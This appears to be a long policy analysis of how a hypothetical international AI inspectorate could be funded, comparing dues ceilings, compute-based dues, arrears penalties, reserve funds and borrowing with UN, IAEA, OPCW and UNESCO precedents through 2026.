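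In the model inspectorate, a 10 percent ceiling would cut American dues from $88 million to $40 million and Chinese dues from $80 million to $40 million. The annual loss if both stopped paying would fall from $168 million to $80 million. The other members would pay $320 million instead of $232 million, which would raise their share of the budget from 58 to 80 percent. Each of their bills would rise by 38 percent. If both states reach the ceiling, a ceiling of c, expressed as a fraction of the budget, multiplies the other members' bills by (1 − 2c) / 0.58.

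| Ceiling | US and China together | All other members | Rise in other members' dues | Cash runs out if neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 percent (current rates) | $168 million | $232 million | None | Late July |
| 15 percent | $120 million | $280 million | 21 percent | Mid-September |
| 12 percent | $96 million | $304 million | 31 percent | Early October |
| 10 percent | $80 million | $320 million | 38 percent | Third week of October |

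The last column assumes, as before, that the inspectorate spends evenly, has no reserve and receives everyone else's money in January.

Late payment would do much less harm with a ceiling of 10 percent. If both governments paid in full at the end of September, their money would arrive more than two weeks before the cash ran out, whereas at current rates the inspectorate would have run out in July. This is probably the best argument for the lower ceiling, since China's usual problem is paying late.

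The ceiling would help less against outright refusal. If neither government ever paid, a fifth of the budget would still be missing. The OPCW announced its December pause when it was missing a quarter. The inspectorate would be only slightly better off, and would probably have to cut inspections unless it had savings.

### Who would accept it

The bill would go mainly to rich American allies. Japan's rate would rise from 6.9 to about 9.6 percent, just under the ceiling, and its dues from $27.7 million to $38.2 million. Germany's dues would rise from $22.8 million to $31.4 million. Together, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada would pay about $39 million of the $88 million that the United States and China no longer owed. For countries at the bottom of the scale, dues would rise only from $4,000, which is 0.001 percent of the budget, to about $5,500. A lower ceiling would therefore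 do almost nothing about the old American complaint that too many members pay next to nothing.

Dues would also be far from proportional to capacity to pay. The United States and China have about 43 percent of world income but would provide 20 percent of the money, leaving 80 percent to countries with the other 57 percent of income. Germany or Japan would pay far more than three times as much per dollar of income as the United States.

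The governments that would have to pay already think they pay too much. Some members of the Committee on Contributions have pointed out that most countries above the low-income threshold were paying about 30 percent more than their share of world income. One proposal would limit this premium to 20 percent. A 10 percent ceiling would raise Germany's premium to about 74 percent. Other members opposed the 20 percent limit because it would undo part of the discount for poorer countries. They said that if there had to be a limit, it should protect developing countries and China.

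China might reconsider its criticism of ceilings if one saved it money. The Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China on the scale, has for years described the 22 percent ceiling as a political compromise at odds with capacity to pay. That view was easy for China to hold when the ceiling saved money only for the United States, but a 10 percent ceiling would save China $40 million a year in the model inspectorate.

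The American objection about influence has some basis. Raphaël Viana David, who researches UN funding, describes a "major donor syndrome" in which the largest contributors expect the organization to reflect their priorities, GZERO Media reports. He found cases where China and Russia blocked or cut money for UN human rights investigations. But dues would be a minor source of American influence over an AI inspectorate. Inspectors would need access to American data centers and probably American chip expertise, and the United States would control both however little it paid.

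A lower ceiling would also limit the other government's influence, which may be the easiest argument to make for it in Washington. Schaefer, who sat on the Committee on Contributions from 2019 to 2021, wants other members to adopt the 25 percent ceiling on peacekeeping. He argues that it would now also limit China's financial leverage as China's rate rises. Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States, though each government would have to give up leverage it might want to use.

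A deal with the allies is conceivable because the amounts are small. Germany's extra $8.6 million would be a minor item in its national budget. It would be much harder to ask the allies to accept the same ceiling on the UN's regular budget, which is about nine times as large. They would want something in return, most likely seats on the governing council. They might also reasonably ask why they should pay more when American and Chinese companies would create most of the inspection work.

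### Dues based on computing power

Curl favors the principle that members that benefit more should pay higher dues. The International Maritime Organization charges by tonnage, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the largest ship registries, get some of the biggest bills. For AI, the principle would most naturally mean charging members according to their computing power.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, is the most detailed public count of AI computing power by country. It covers about 500 large computing clusters. As of March 2025, about 75 percent of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. These shares are approximate and getting old, because the dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and companies have been building very quickly since then. Even a fairly big error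 would still leave the United States ahead.

With those shares and no ceiling, the United States would owe the model inspectorate $300 million a year, China $60 million, and everyone else together $40 million. If the United States stopped paying, the cash would run out at the end of March, or in early February if China stopped as well. The two countries' combined share of the budget would be 90 percent, more than double what it would be under the UN scale.

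A cap low enough to solve this problem would mostly abandon the principle that members pay in proportion to their computing power. Suppose the cap is 22 percent. The American share would fall from 75 percent to 22, and the excess would go to the other members in proportion to their computing power. China would take on enough of the excess to reach the cap too. The two would then owe $88 million each, or $176 million together, slightly more than under the UN scale. The remaining members, with 10 percent of the computing power, would pay 56 percent of the budget. A country with 1 percent of the world's AI computing power would owe about $22 million, as much as Germany would pay under the UN scale.

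The shipping comparison has other weaknesses. A shipowner can choose almost any flag, so tonnage is spread among countries that compete for registrations and collect fees from the owners. None of the three largest registries belongs to a great power with much to gain from crippling the IMO. Computing power, by contrast, is concentrated in the United States and China, which might well want to slow an inspectorate down.

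Computing power also may not measure how much a country benefits from the inspectorate. A country with a large fleet clearly benefits from the IMO, because ships need common safety rules to trade between ports. The main benefit of an AI inspectorate would be a lower risk of disaster, which countries without data centers would share. Computing power is, however, a fairly good measure of how much inspecting there is to do.

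Another drawback of a scale based on computing power is that states would pay according to the number the inspectorate was trying to verify. Without a cap, hiding 1 percent of the world's computing power would save a government $4 million a year. This is little compared with the cost of the chips, and a government hiding a data center would usually have bigger reasons for doing so. Still, it would be odd to give every member even a small financial reason to declare fewer chips than it had. The UN scale avoids this by using national income statistics, which governments compile for many other purposes and which would be very expensive to falsify just to save on dues.

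## Loss of vote and other penalties for arrears

Even with a 10 percent ceiling, the United States and China would each owe the model inspectorate $40 million a year, and either could decide not to pay. A treaty can penalize nonpayment, usually by taking away a member's vote once its debt reaches two years' dues. This penalty has a mixed record with powerful members. The UN backed away from using it on the Soviet Union, and UNESCO used it on the United States and got no money. In 2026, however, the United States paid the UN $725 million a few months before it was due to lose its vote.

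### The duty to pay

Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, members pay the organization's expenses in shares set by the General Assembly. Under Article 19, a member has no vote in the Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years. The Assembly may let it vote anyway if the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The full text of both articles is in the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget*.

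Article 17 doesn't define "expenses", and in the early 1960s this caused a dispute. The Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. They denied that the Assembly could bill members for these operations as it did for ordinary running costs. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the court decided by nine votes to five that both operations counted as expenses of the organization. It held that once the Assembly divides up the costs, each member is obliged to pay its share.

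The judges added that even if the wrong UN organ had authorized an operation, members might still have to pay for it. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule. Without one, a government could claim that an inspection it disliked went beyond the treaty and deduct the cost from its dues. But the Court's opinion was only advisory, the Soviet and French judges dissented, and neither government paid.

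The duty to pay also applies to members that want reforms first. India told the UN's budget committee in October 2026 that the Charter requires full, timely and unconditional payment, Business Standard reports.

The two weapons inspectorates have almost the same penalty as the UN. Article XIX of the IAEA's Statute and Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the OPCW, both set the limit at two years' dues and allow the same exception. But their wording is broader, because a member over the limit has no vote "in the Agency" or "in the Organization", which seems to include the smaller governing councils as well as the conference of all members. At the UN, by contrast, a permanent member that lost its Assembly vote would keep its veto in the Security Council, as Eugene Chen, a former UN official, points out in casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the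 UN?* (2025).

### What a two-year limit permits

In January 2026 Venezuela could not vote in the General Assembly because it owed $38 million. The United States could still vote, though it owed nearly $2.2 billion towards the regular budget, including that year's bill, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026). Article 19 compares a member's debt with its own dues, so the members that can do the most damage by not paying can also owe the most before losing their vote.

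In the model inspectorate, a country at the bottom of the scale pays $4,000 a year and would lose its vote once it owed $8,000. The United States would lose its vote at $176 million and China at $160 million. Together they could owe almost $336 million, or 84 percent of a year's budget, without penalty.

Suppose the United States pays nothing from the inspectorate's first January, and the secretariat checks debts every 1 January. The United States would lose its vote at the start of the third year, when it would owe exactly $176 million, unless it made a token payment the day before. From then on, it would have to pay about $88 million a year to stay under the limit, because each new bill adds that much to the debt. The inspectorate would then get a full year's dues every year, but it might never receive the missing $176 million. The rule therefore lets a government that wants to keep its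 vote withhold about two years' dues indefinitely, without interest.

A government that pays part of its bill can keep its vote for longer. If the United States paid the model inspectorate a fifth of its bill every year, the share it had paid the OPCW by October 2026, it would owe $140.8 million after two years and $211.2 million after three, so it would keep its vote until the start of the fourth year. If China paid in full every October, it would owe nothing on 1 January, so it would never come near the limit.

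The arrears limit was too high to matter in the IAEA's recent cash shortage. The United States could owe the agency about €200 million before losing its vote, while all the members together owed €124.2 million at the end of 2025.

American debt to the UN's regular budget grew from $995 million to $1,495 million in the year to September 2025, according to a United Nations (2025) presentation. In February 2026 the United States paid $160 million, less than 5 percent of its total debt to the UN. Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, told reporters that this was "obviously not in full" (Reuters, 2026), but the Charter gave her no stronger way to respond.

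### The Soviet Union and France, 1964–1965

By the end of 1964 the Soviet Union's debt had passed the two-year limit and France was about to reach it. The United States insisted that Article 19 applied. The Soviet Union hinted that it would leave the UN if it lost its vote. The other members avoided the question by not holding votes, so for months the Assembly dealt only with business to which nobody objected. Lord Caradon, the British delegate, later called this period a "vast voteless wilderness" at the UN General Assembly's *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965).

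Albania forced one procedural vote, in February 1965, and its delegate claimed that the vote had called Washington's bluff. Albania was not neutral, but the American position was collapsing. In December 1964 George Thomson, a British minister, had told the UK Parliament that his government was working for a settlement in accordance with the Charter. By the summer of 1965 Britain wanted to concede more than the United States did, and Canada had said it could no longer support applying Article 19. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, reported both positions in the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* and recommended giving way.

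On 1 September 1965 the Assembly agreed not to raise Article 19 over the two peacekeeping forces, so the Soviet Union and France kept their votes. The Assembly would cover the shortfall with voluntary contributions, including substantial ones from highly developed countries.

In return, Rusk argued that if the UN would not make major powers pay for operations they opposed, the United States should not feel bound to pay for operations it opposed either. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said this publicly in August 1965. Washington began withholding dues in 1980, according to Chen. The United States had already claimed the right to do something similar, but that does not show that the 1965 settlement caused the withholding.

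Better drafting might have helped a little. During the crisis, governments disagreed about whether the Assembly had to vote before a member lost its rights. The Secretary-General later took the view, in a UN General Assembly (1968) document, that the penalty applies automatically and members vote only if someone disputes the figures or the debtor asks for an exemption. An AI treaty could make this explicit, so that other governments would not have to accuse a superpower. But the members in 1965 mainly wanted to keep the Soviet Union in the UN, and they would probably have found a way around an automatic rule too. The members of an AI treaty would have at least as much reason to keep the United States and China in.

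### UNESCO and the United States

The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member, and lost its vote in the General Conference in November 2013. It could have asked for an exemption, but it missed the deadline for explaining its debt and proposing a repayment plan.

Losing its vote in UNESCO had no visible effect on US payments. Well over half of the dues that the United States withheld built up after it had lost the vote. The Obama administration wanted to pay and asked Congress to waive the laws that forbade it, but Congress refused, so the penalty fell on a State Department that could not legally have paid.

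The penalty was also fairly mild, since it did not apply in the Executive Board, the smaller body that oversees UNESCO's work between conferences. Other members re-elected the United States to the Board in 2015, and in 2016 it voted there against a resolution on Jerusalem.

In October 2017 the State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO at the end of 2018, citing a need for reform, anti-Israel bias and "mounting arrears". The debt was supposed to pressure the United States into paying, but it became one of the reasons for leaving.

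The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, after Congress allowed payments again, and promised to clear its debt over several years. The Biden administration's main argument was that China had gained influence while the United States was away, including over UNESCO's guidance on AI. Rivalry with China seems to have done more than the loss of the vote to bring American money back. A change of president was enough to reverse the decision to rejoin, and in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of 2026.

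### The American payment of September 2026

By 2026 the United States was also close to the arrears limit at the UN. Chen forecast in his casquebleu post that total American arrears would pass $5.3 billion that year. He thought the United States might have to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027, which implies a limit of roughly $4.3 billion. He doubted it would pay that much and expected it to lose its vote in 2027 or 2028.

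In September the United States paid $102 million for peacekeeping and then $725 million towards the regular budget. With the $160 million it paid in February, this comes to $987 million. Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026) reports UN spokesperson Farhan Haq as saying that the country still owed the regular budget $1.312 billion but was no longer at risk of losing its vote for 2027. Its total debt at the end of September was $4.26 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service figure cited in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

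Both figures are very close to Chen's estimates, which suggests that someone in Washington had made the same calculation. But his estimates were rough, and in August he told Reuters that $725 million alone would probably not save the vote. The payment could also have other explanations. The $725 million is slightly less than one year of American dues to the regular budget, about $759 million. Most of the payment went to that budget, although money for peacekeeping would have protected the vote just as well, because Article 19 counts the debts together.

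The limit doesn't explain the timing especially well either. The United States would not have lost its vote until January, so it could have waited until December. It paid a week before world leaders, including President Trump, were due to gather at the Assembly. The Jerusalem Post reported that the US government gave no reason for the payment when Reuters first asked, though an American official said that any payments would depend on continued UN reforms.

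The limit most likely set a minimum for the year's payments, while other aims determined when Washington paid and which budget got the money. An earlier case also suggests this. The United States came close to losing its vote at the end of 1999 and paid enough of its debt to keep it.

If so, the penalty works best as a threat to a government that still wants its vote and is legally free to pay. Even then, the government pays only enough to keep its debt under the limit. In May 2026 the United States owed the UN about $4.28 billion. It paid $827 million in September but still owed $4.26 billion at the end of that month, because its peacekeeping debt had grown from $2.2 billion to $2.95 billion. It still owed the regular budget about 1.7 years' dues. An equivalent debt to the model inspectorate would be $152 million, or 38 percent of a year's budget.

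### When a penalty drives a state out

A harsher penalty might bring in more money, but it might also lead a government to leave the treaty. This is a real possibility with the United States, which is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies, according to Legis1.

Suppose membership is worth V a year to a government, its dues are D, and the penalty for withholding them reduces the value of membership by P. The government gains V − D if it pays, V − P if it stays without paying, and nothing if it leaves. If V is greater than D, raising P gives it a reason to pay but no reason to leave, since it can always avoid the penalty by paying. A government that cannot pay, or will not under any circumstances, can only stay without paying or leave, so it will leave once P is greater than V.

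By this reasoning, the risk comes mainly from governments whose legislatures have blocked payment, as Congress did with US dues to UNESCO. The calculation leaves out national pride, which could make a government withdraw over a penalty it could easily have avoided. It also gives too little weight to the leverage that a government withholding money to force reforms would lose by paying.

A government would probably lose much more by leaving an AI inspectorate than by leaving UNESCO. It could no longer count on inspections of its rival, and the rival might leave too. The inspectorate could therefore risk somewhat stronger penalties, provided that V is large for both governments.

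### Shorter limits

The simplest change is to lower the limit. The commission preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty already takes away a member's vote if it hasn't paid in full within 365 days of being billed. In the model inspectorate, different limits would allow these debts:

| Limit | United States | Both together | Share of a year's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' dues | $176 million | $336 million | 84 percent |
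| One year's dues | $88 million | $168 million | 42 percent |
| Six months' dues | $44 million | $84 million | 21 percent |
| Three months' dues | $22 million | $42 million | 10.5 percent |

A very short limit on arrears would suspend too many countries' votes. By 18 August 2026, 64 of the UN's 193 members had not paid that year's regular dues in full, and a body that suspended a third of its members every summer would soon have to grant exemptions. A limit of one year's dues, checked each January, would spare governments that pay late but within the year. It would also halve what the United States and China could owe before losing their votes, compared with the UN's two-year limit. Poor countries in real difficulty could apply for an exemption, as they do at the UN, where the Committee on Contributions advises the Assembly. The treaty should say that a legislature's refusal to provide the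 money does not count as a reason beyond a government's control, and so does not justify an exemption.

A treaty could also measure a member's debt against the whole budget. If members lost their vote when they owed 5 percent of the budget, or $20 million, the United States would reach the limit by withholding less than three months' dues. Only the United States, China, Japan and Germany have annual dues above $20 million. The United States and China would see that the rule was aimed at them and might refuse to sign a treaty that included it.

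### Interest and refunds

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, charges interest on late dues at 3 percent a year at first and 6 percent from July. At those rates, the United States would owe the model inspectorate roughly $2 million extra if it paid its $88 million at the end of September. That would help cover the cost of the delay, and it is too small a sum for any government to leave a treaty over. Interest suits China's habit of paying late. It would do much less against outright refusal, since a government that won't pay its dues probably won't pay interest on them either. On a debt of $176 million, 6 percent would add about $10.6 million a year to the unpaid bill.

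The UN returns unspent money to its members at the end of the year, even to those that have not paid their dues. In January 2026 Guterres asked the Assembly to change this rule. If the model inspectorate left $40 million unspent because American dues had not arrived, the same rule would entitle the United States to $8.8 million of it. Refusing refunds to members in arrears is about as safe as a penalty can be, and it would stop the inspectorate from promising to return money it never received.

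### Council seats, staff posts and inspection data

Taking away a council seat would hurt a member far more than taking away its vote in a conference of all members, but it would also be much more dangerous. If the United States lost its seat while China kept one, and the council then ordered an inspection of an American data center, Washington might well refuse to admit the inspectors. On the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, suspending one government would leave the other to set the budget alone, which neither would accept. A safer rule would stop a member in arrears from voting on the budget and senior appointments but still let it vote on inspections and violations.

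An inspectorate could also stop hiring citizens of countries in arrears. This would probably hurt the inspectorate more than the governments, because many of the engineers who understand advanced chips and large training runs are American or Chinese. It would also fit badly with the principle that international staff do not represent their governments. Limiting the rule to a few senior posts would do less damage but would give a government less reason to pay.

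The strongest penalty would be to withhold inspection data, which may be worth more to each government than its dues. But if the inspectorate stopped telling Washington what it found in China, American officials would have to rely on their own intelligence and might assume the worst. They could then decide that the treaty no longer protected them and restart the training runs it was meant to prevent. The inspectorate could instead withhold only technical briefings and detailed analysis, while still reporting any suspected violation to every member. It would have to do this early in a dispute, because once it ran out of money it would have little new data to withhold.

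## Reserve funds and borrowing

Even a penalty that works may take a year or more to bring in money, and the inspectorate has to pay salaries in the meantime. It could pay them from a reserve or borrow. Neither draft AI treaty creates a reserve. The UN has one but still came close to running out of cash in 2026, partly because its rules required it to return money it had never received.

### How a working capital fund works

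A working capital fund is cash that members advance to an organization so that it can pay its bills before their dues arrive. The UN's fund was $250 million in 2025. The UN Secretariat's *Assessment of Member States' advances to the Working Capital Fund for 2025* (2025) lists each member's advance, which follows the same scale as its dues. The United States had to advance $55 million, China $50 million, and the members at the bottom of the scale $2,500 each. Each advance remains credited to the member that made it. When a new scale took effect that year, China had to add $11.9 million, while Japan, whose rate had fallen, had its dues reduced by $2.8 million.

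When dues are late, the secretariat spends from the reserve fund and repays it as the dues come in, so the same money can cover a late payment every summer for decades. If the dues never come, the secretariat cannot repay the fund. The fund then stays empty until members put in more, which would leave those that had paid their own dues covering the missing ones too.

The UN's reserve fund is small for covering major contributors' missed payments. Members' bills for 2025 came to about $3.5 billion, after credits for an internal tax that UN staff pay on their salaries. The fund was 7.2 percent of that, or about 26 days' spending. It also depends on those same contributors, since the United States and China owe 42 percent of the advances that finance it.

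### How long a reserve lasts

If the other members' dues arrive evenly through the year, a government that withholds everything leaves the same gap each month: its share of the budget, divided by 12. Dividing the reserve by that gap gives

months covered = 12 × reserve ÷ (exposure × budget)

A reserve of 7.2 percent would give the model inspectorate about $29 million. The table shows how long this and larger reserves would last.

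| Reserve | Share of budget | United States pays nothing | China pays nothing | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29 million | 7.2 percent | 3.9 months | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |
| $68 million | 17 percent | 9.3 months | 10.2 months | 4.9 months |
| $100 million | 25 percent | 13.6 months | 15 months | 7.1 months |
| $168 million | 42 percent | 22.9 months | 25.2 months | 12 months |
| $336 million | 84 percent | 45.8 months | 50.4 months | 24 months |

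The formula gives a different kind of answer from the run-out dates in earlier examples, which assumed that everyone else pays in January. With those payments, the inspectorate has no shortage until October, but by then it has spent them all and has to pay every bill from the reserve. The $29 million would last only 26 days, until early November. Either way, the inspectorate would end the year $59 million short.

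A reserve of $68 million would carry the inspectorate through if both governments waited until the end of September to pay in full. The reserve would be empty by the day the money arrived and full again by the end of December. The sum is fairly modest, and it would fully cover the gap left by China's usual late payment.

In the scenario based on their recent behavior, the United States pays a fifth of its dues in January and China pays in full at the end of October. A reserve of about $84 million would get the inspectorate through the year. China's late payment would partly refill the reserve, but because of the unpaid American dues, it would start the second year with only $13 million. If both governments did the same again, the inspectorate would run out of cash in late August.

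The OPCW's €8 million reserve was larger than the UN's relative to its budget, but by the formula it would cover the dues missing in 2026 for only about four and a half months.

The inspectorate would need a reserve of $336 million to cover two years in which neither the United States nor China pays. Under a two-year limit on unpaid dues, the two could owe that same amount before losing their votes, so the reserve would run out just as the penalty began. A one-year limit would halve the reserve needed to reach that point. A 10 percent ceiling on dues would also reduce it, to $160 million for two years without payment from either country.

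### The UN's refund rule

A rule that was 75 years old by 2026 gave UN members, even those in arrears, a share of the UN's unspent money as a credit against later bills. Returning unspent money makes sense when a project costs less than planned, but the UN also underspends when members don't pay, because it cuts its spending to fit its cash. *UN risks going broke by August end* (Louis, 2026) reports that the United States received a credit of about $65 million for 2024.

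In the model inspectorate, the same rule would make the effect of one government's refusal grow every year. Suppose the United States never pays, the inspectorate has no reserve, and credits come off the next year's bills. In the first year the inspectorate collects and spends $312 million. The missing $88 million counts as unspent, so it becomes a credit for all members, including $68.6 million for the ones that paid. They deduct this from their second-year dues, and the inspectorate collects $243 million. In the third year it collects $190 million, and in the fourth $148 million. Each year it has 78 percent of what it had the year before:

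cash in year n = budget × (1 − exposure)ⁿ

After four years, a government that owed 22 percent of the budget would have cut that budget by 63 percent. The same process was under way at the UN, but more slowly, because credits take longer to reach members' bills there and the United States usually paid something. UN officials warned that the UN would have to give back about $1.3 billion in 2027 across its regular and peacekeeping budgets, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis*.

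Guterres proposed suspending the credits whenever a cash shortage threatened the following year's budget, but the General Assembly postponed the decision until its autumn 2025 session, according to Global Issues' *UN faces 'race to bankruptcy' as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025). In December 2025 the Assembly cut the budget to $3.45 billion and included some provisions on credits in a budget resolution, but it left the basic rule in place.

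The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.568 billion in unpaid regular-budget dues, more than double the figure a year earlier and over six times its working capital fund. It began 2026 with no liquidity reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*.

On 30 June 2026 the UN General Assembly changed its rule on returning unspent money to members. Under its *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN still returns unspent money if it has the cash from that year's dues. It also returns income above forecast and money set aside for earlier bills that it turned out not to need. It keeps the part that went unspent because a member didn't pay, and records it in a separate account for that member, for information only. If a member in arrears is due a credit, the UN deducts it from what the member owes.

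The resolution treats countries differently if outside financial restrictions have stopped their payments. Russia's delegate had raised the problem of sanctions that block bank transfers. An AI inspectorate might need a similar provision, since the United States and China could sanction each other's banks.

The change greatly reduces the amount the UN has to return. Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, had expected to return roughly $1.5 billion: about $225 million in peacekeeping money in July 2026, $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027 and another $900 million in peacekeeping money in July 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He now expected to return around $320 million over the following 12 months. In the model inspectorate, the new rule would hold income at $312 million a year instead of letting it shrink. But the UN's version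 is a four-year trial, and the Assembly will decide during its 83rd session, which begins in 2028, whether to continue it.

The new rule also has a gap. If the UN collects more in a year than that year's total bill, it must return the excess, even when the extra money comes from payments towards old debts. Suppose the United States withheld its $88 million in dues from the model inspectorate one year and paid both years' dues the next. The inspectorate would collect $488 million in the second year against a bill of $400 million. As the resolution is worded, it would apparently have to return the extra $88 million even if it had emptied its reserve to get through the first year. An AI treaty should put repaid arrears into the reserve first and give members credits only once the reserve is full.

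### Why cash was still running out in July 2026

The day after the vote, Ramanathan told reporters that the UN had no cash for its regular budget beyond August. The new rule stopped the UN from losing $420 million the following January, but it brought in no money in the summer of 2026, when the two largest contributors still owed most of their dues. The United States had told the UN to expect payments in April and July, RIA Novosti reported, but the April payment never came.

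In January Guterres said that the UN's cash could run out by July, as The Independent reported in *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says*. In May officials said that the UN could meet its legal obligations until mid-August, and in July they said the end of August. These changes don't show that the warnings were exaggerated, because the UN had put off the date by spending less, as Ramanathan explained to Bloomberg. He planned to pay for the September meeting of world leaders by "stopping other payments". A body without a reserve can sometimes avoid missing its payroll, but its work suffers first. For an AI inspectorate, the easiest spending to postpone would probably be travel, and inspections would be delayed as a result.

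The American and Chinese payments arrived in September. The UN listed $641.4 million for China, but that figure probably includes earlier instalments, since China had owed only about $430 million in July. In October, India's delegate called the third-quarter payments a "respite" that "needs to be sustained" and said that the UN's cash balance was still low, according to The Tribune's *Consistently paid its UN assessments in full, on time* (2026).

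### Borrowing from other accounts

An organization that has used up its reserve can borrow from its own accounts. In the 1990s the UN covered gaps in its regular budget with peacekeeping cash, and the governments that had sent troops waited longer for the UN to reimburse them. In effect those governments, many of them poor, were lending money to cover American arrears, and they may still be doing so. When the refund rule changed, Brazil's delegate said the UN's cash problems were harming countries that contribute troops and police.

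The model inspectorate might have an account of voluntary contributions for cameras and verification hardware. It could borrow from that account to cover a late Chinese payment, if the donors had agreed to this in advance. If it borrowed to cover dues that never came, it would eventually have no money left to equip its inspectors. Donors who saw this happen once would probably put stricter conditions on their next gift.

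### The UN bonds of 1961

The UN has also borrowed from governments. In December 1961, the General Assembly authorized the sale of $200 million in UN bonds, more than twice the regular budget at the time. On the same day, it asked the International Court of Justice whether members had to pay for peacekeeping. The bonds paid 2 percent interest and ran for 25 years, terms that few commercial investors would have wanted. Governments bought about $170 million of them. The United States bought a little under half, after Congress had agreed to lend no more than the other buyers combined.

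The UN put the repayments into its regular budget, so every member owed a share, including those that had refused to pay for the peacekeeping forces. The regular budget was also much harder to dispute. Borrowing gave the UN money at once and spread the cost over 25 years, but the Soviet Union also refused to pay its share of the repayments.

On the same terms, the model inspectorate could borrow a year's American dues, $88 million, and repay about $4.5 million a year. It could easily afford to do this once. If the United States never paid and the inspectorate borrowed again every year, annual repayments would reach $45 million after ten years, or 11 percent of the budget. At 5 percent interest, they would reach $62 million. The other members would also have to cover the American share of the repayments, so borrowing would only delay their choice between paying more and accepting a smaller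 inspectorate.

### Commercial credit

In *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali listed several proposals for dealing with the UN's cash shortages, including one that would have let him borrow commercially if other sources of cash were inadequate. Members never gave the Secretary-General a general power to do this, and a recent Citizen Portal summary of a UN briefing still describes the UN as unable to borrow.

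A bank loan would be a cheap way to cover late payments. If both governments paid at the end of September, the model inspectorate would need to borrow at most $68 million, for about two months. At 5 percent interest, the loan would cost around $300,000. Charging interest on late dues at the ITU's rates would bring in several times as much. A treaty could reasonably allow such loans while capping the amount and requiring repayment within a year.

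A lender would probably be much harder to find if a government has refused to pay its dues. The United States would still owe the money, but a bank couldn't seize American property to collect it, and no court could make Congress approve the payment. The bank would be relying on the other members to repay the loan, and would probably want them to guarantee it. One advantage of a guarantee over a reserve is that nobody has to put up cash at the start. If the members other than the United States and China divided a guarantee for one year's American dues in proportion to their own dues, Germany's share would be about $8.6 million. Germany would have to pay that sum if the United States never paid, the same amount it would pay extra each year under a 10 percent ceiling.

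Some lenders would want influence over the inspectorate. China might offer a loan to cover American dues, the United States might offer one to cover China's, and an AI company might lend money to the body that inspects its data centers. Any of them could then threaten to call in the loan. The treaty should bar loans from inspected companies and from any single government with a large share of the computing power.

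### The case against a large reserve

Governments can fairly object to leaving hundreds of millions of dollars in a reserve. If everyone knows that the inspectorate can survive a late payment, paying late embarrasses the debtor less and gives the other members less reason to complain. A government could also point to the reserve as proof that the inspectorate doesn't need its money.

The UN's experience gives this objection some support, but not much. China and the United States both paid in September 2026, when officials had said the money would run out, so the approaching deadline may have helped. But the United States also protected its vote by paying, and China had been expected to pay around then anyway. The United States paid nothing in 2025, when the UN was also very short of cash. An empty reserve seems an unreliable way to make a government pay, and relying on one would be dangerous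 for an inspectorate.

The inspectorate could reduce the temptation to withhold dues by treating every withdrawal from the reserve as a loan to the member whose dues were missing, to be repaid with interest. This would be fairly effective with a government that intends to pay eventually, but would have little effect on one that doesn't, beyond adding to its debt.

Governments might also ask for their money back. Under the UN's arrangement, the United States would have advanced $74 million of a $336 million reserve and China $67 million, and each might expect a refund if it left the treaty. If both left, the reserve could lose 42 percent of its money when the inspectorate most needed it. An AI treaty could make payments into the reserve permanent, or at least deduct a departing member's arrears from its refund. The inspectorate should also keep the reserve in several currencies and outside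 both countries, since it might not be able to draw on money in an American bank during a dispute with the United States.

The reserve would take years to build. The IAEA spends almost its whole budget, so a similar inspectorate could not expect to save much from ordinary surpluses. A 5 percent surcharge on all members' dues would raise $20 million a year, reaching $100 million in five years and $336 million in the seventeenth year. If the United States and China refused to pay the surcharge, it would raise only $11.6 million a year.

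A reserve of about $100 million, roughly a quarter of the inspectorate's regular budget, looks like the most members would accept. It would cover both governments' late payments, or a little over a year without American dues. Boutros-Ghali proposed the same proportion for the UN's working capital fund, but the UN never reached it. The fund has since grown to the $250 million he suggested, while the budget has grown much faster.

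## Multi-year commitments and annual appropriations

A reserve only covers the gap until dues arrive, and the American share depends on a decision by Congress every year. Governments could instead commit several years' dues at once. This is difficult in the United States because a treaty can create a debt without providing any money to pay it.

### Why a treaty doesn't move American money

Article I, Section 9 of the US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Both the House and the Senate must pass an appropriation, which usually covers one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate but no vote in the House. The Senate could therefore approve an AI treaty that the House then refuses to fund, leaving the United States with dues that its officials could not lawfully pay.

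Most American dues come from a single account, Contributions to International Organizations, which Congress refills each year. It held $1.54 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, according to OpenOMB's *Contributions to International Organizations*. The IAEA and the OPCW depend on this account, and the model inspectorate's $88 million would presumably come from it too. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress usually provides a lump sum, and the executive branch has some leeway in dividing it, often with little or no consultation. A president who disliked the inspectorate could therefore pay other organizations first. Congress could make this harder by specifying an amount for the inspectorate in the law.

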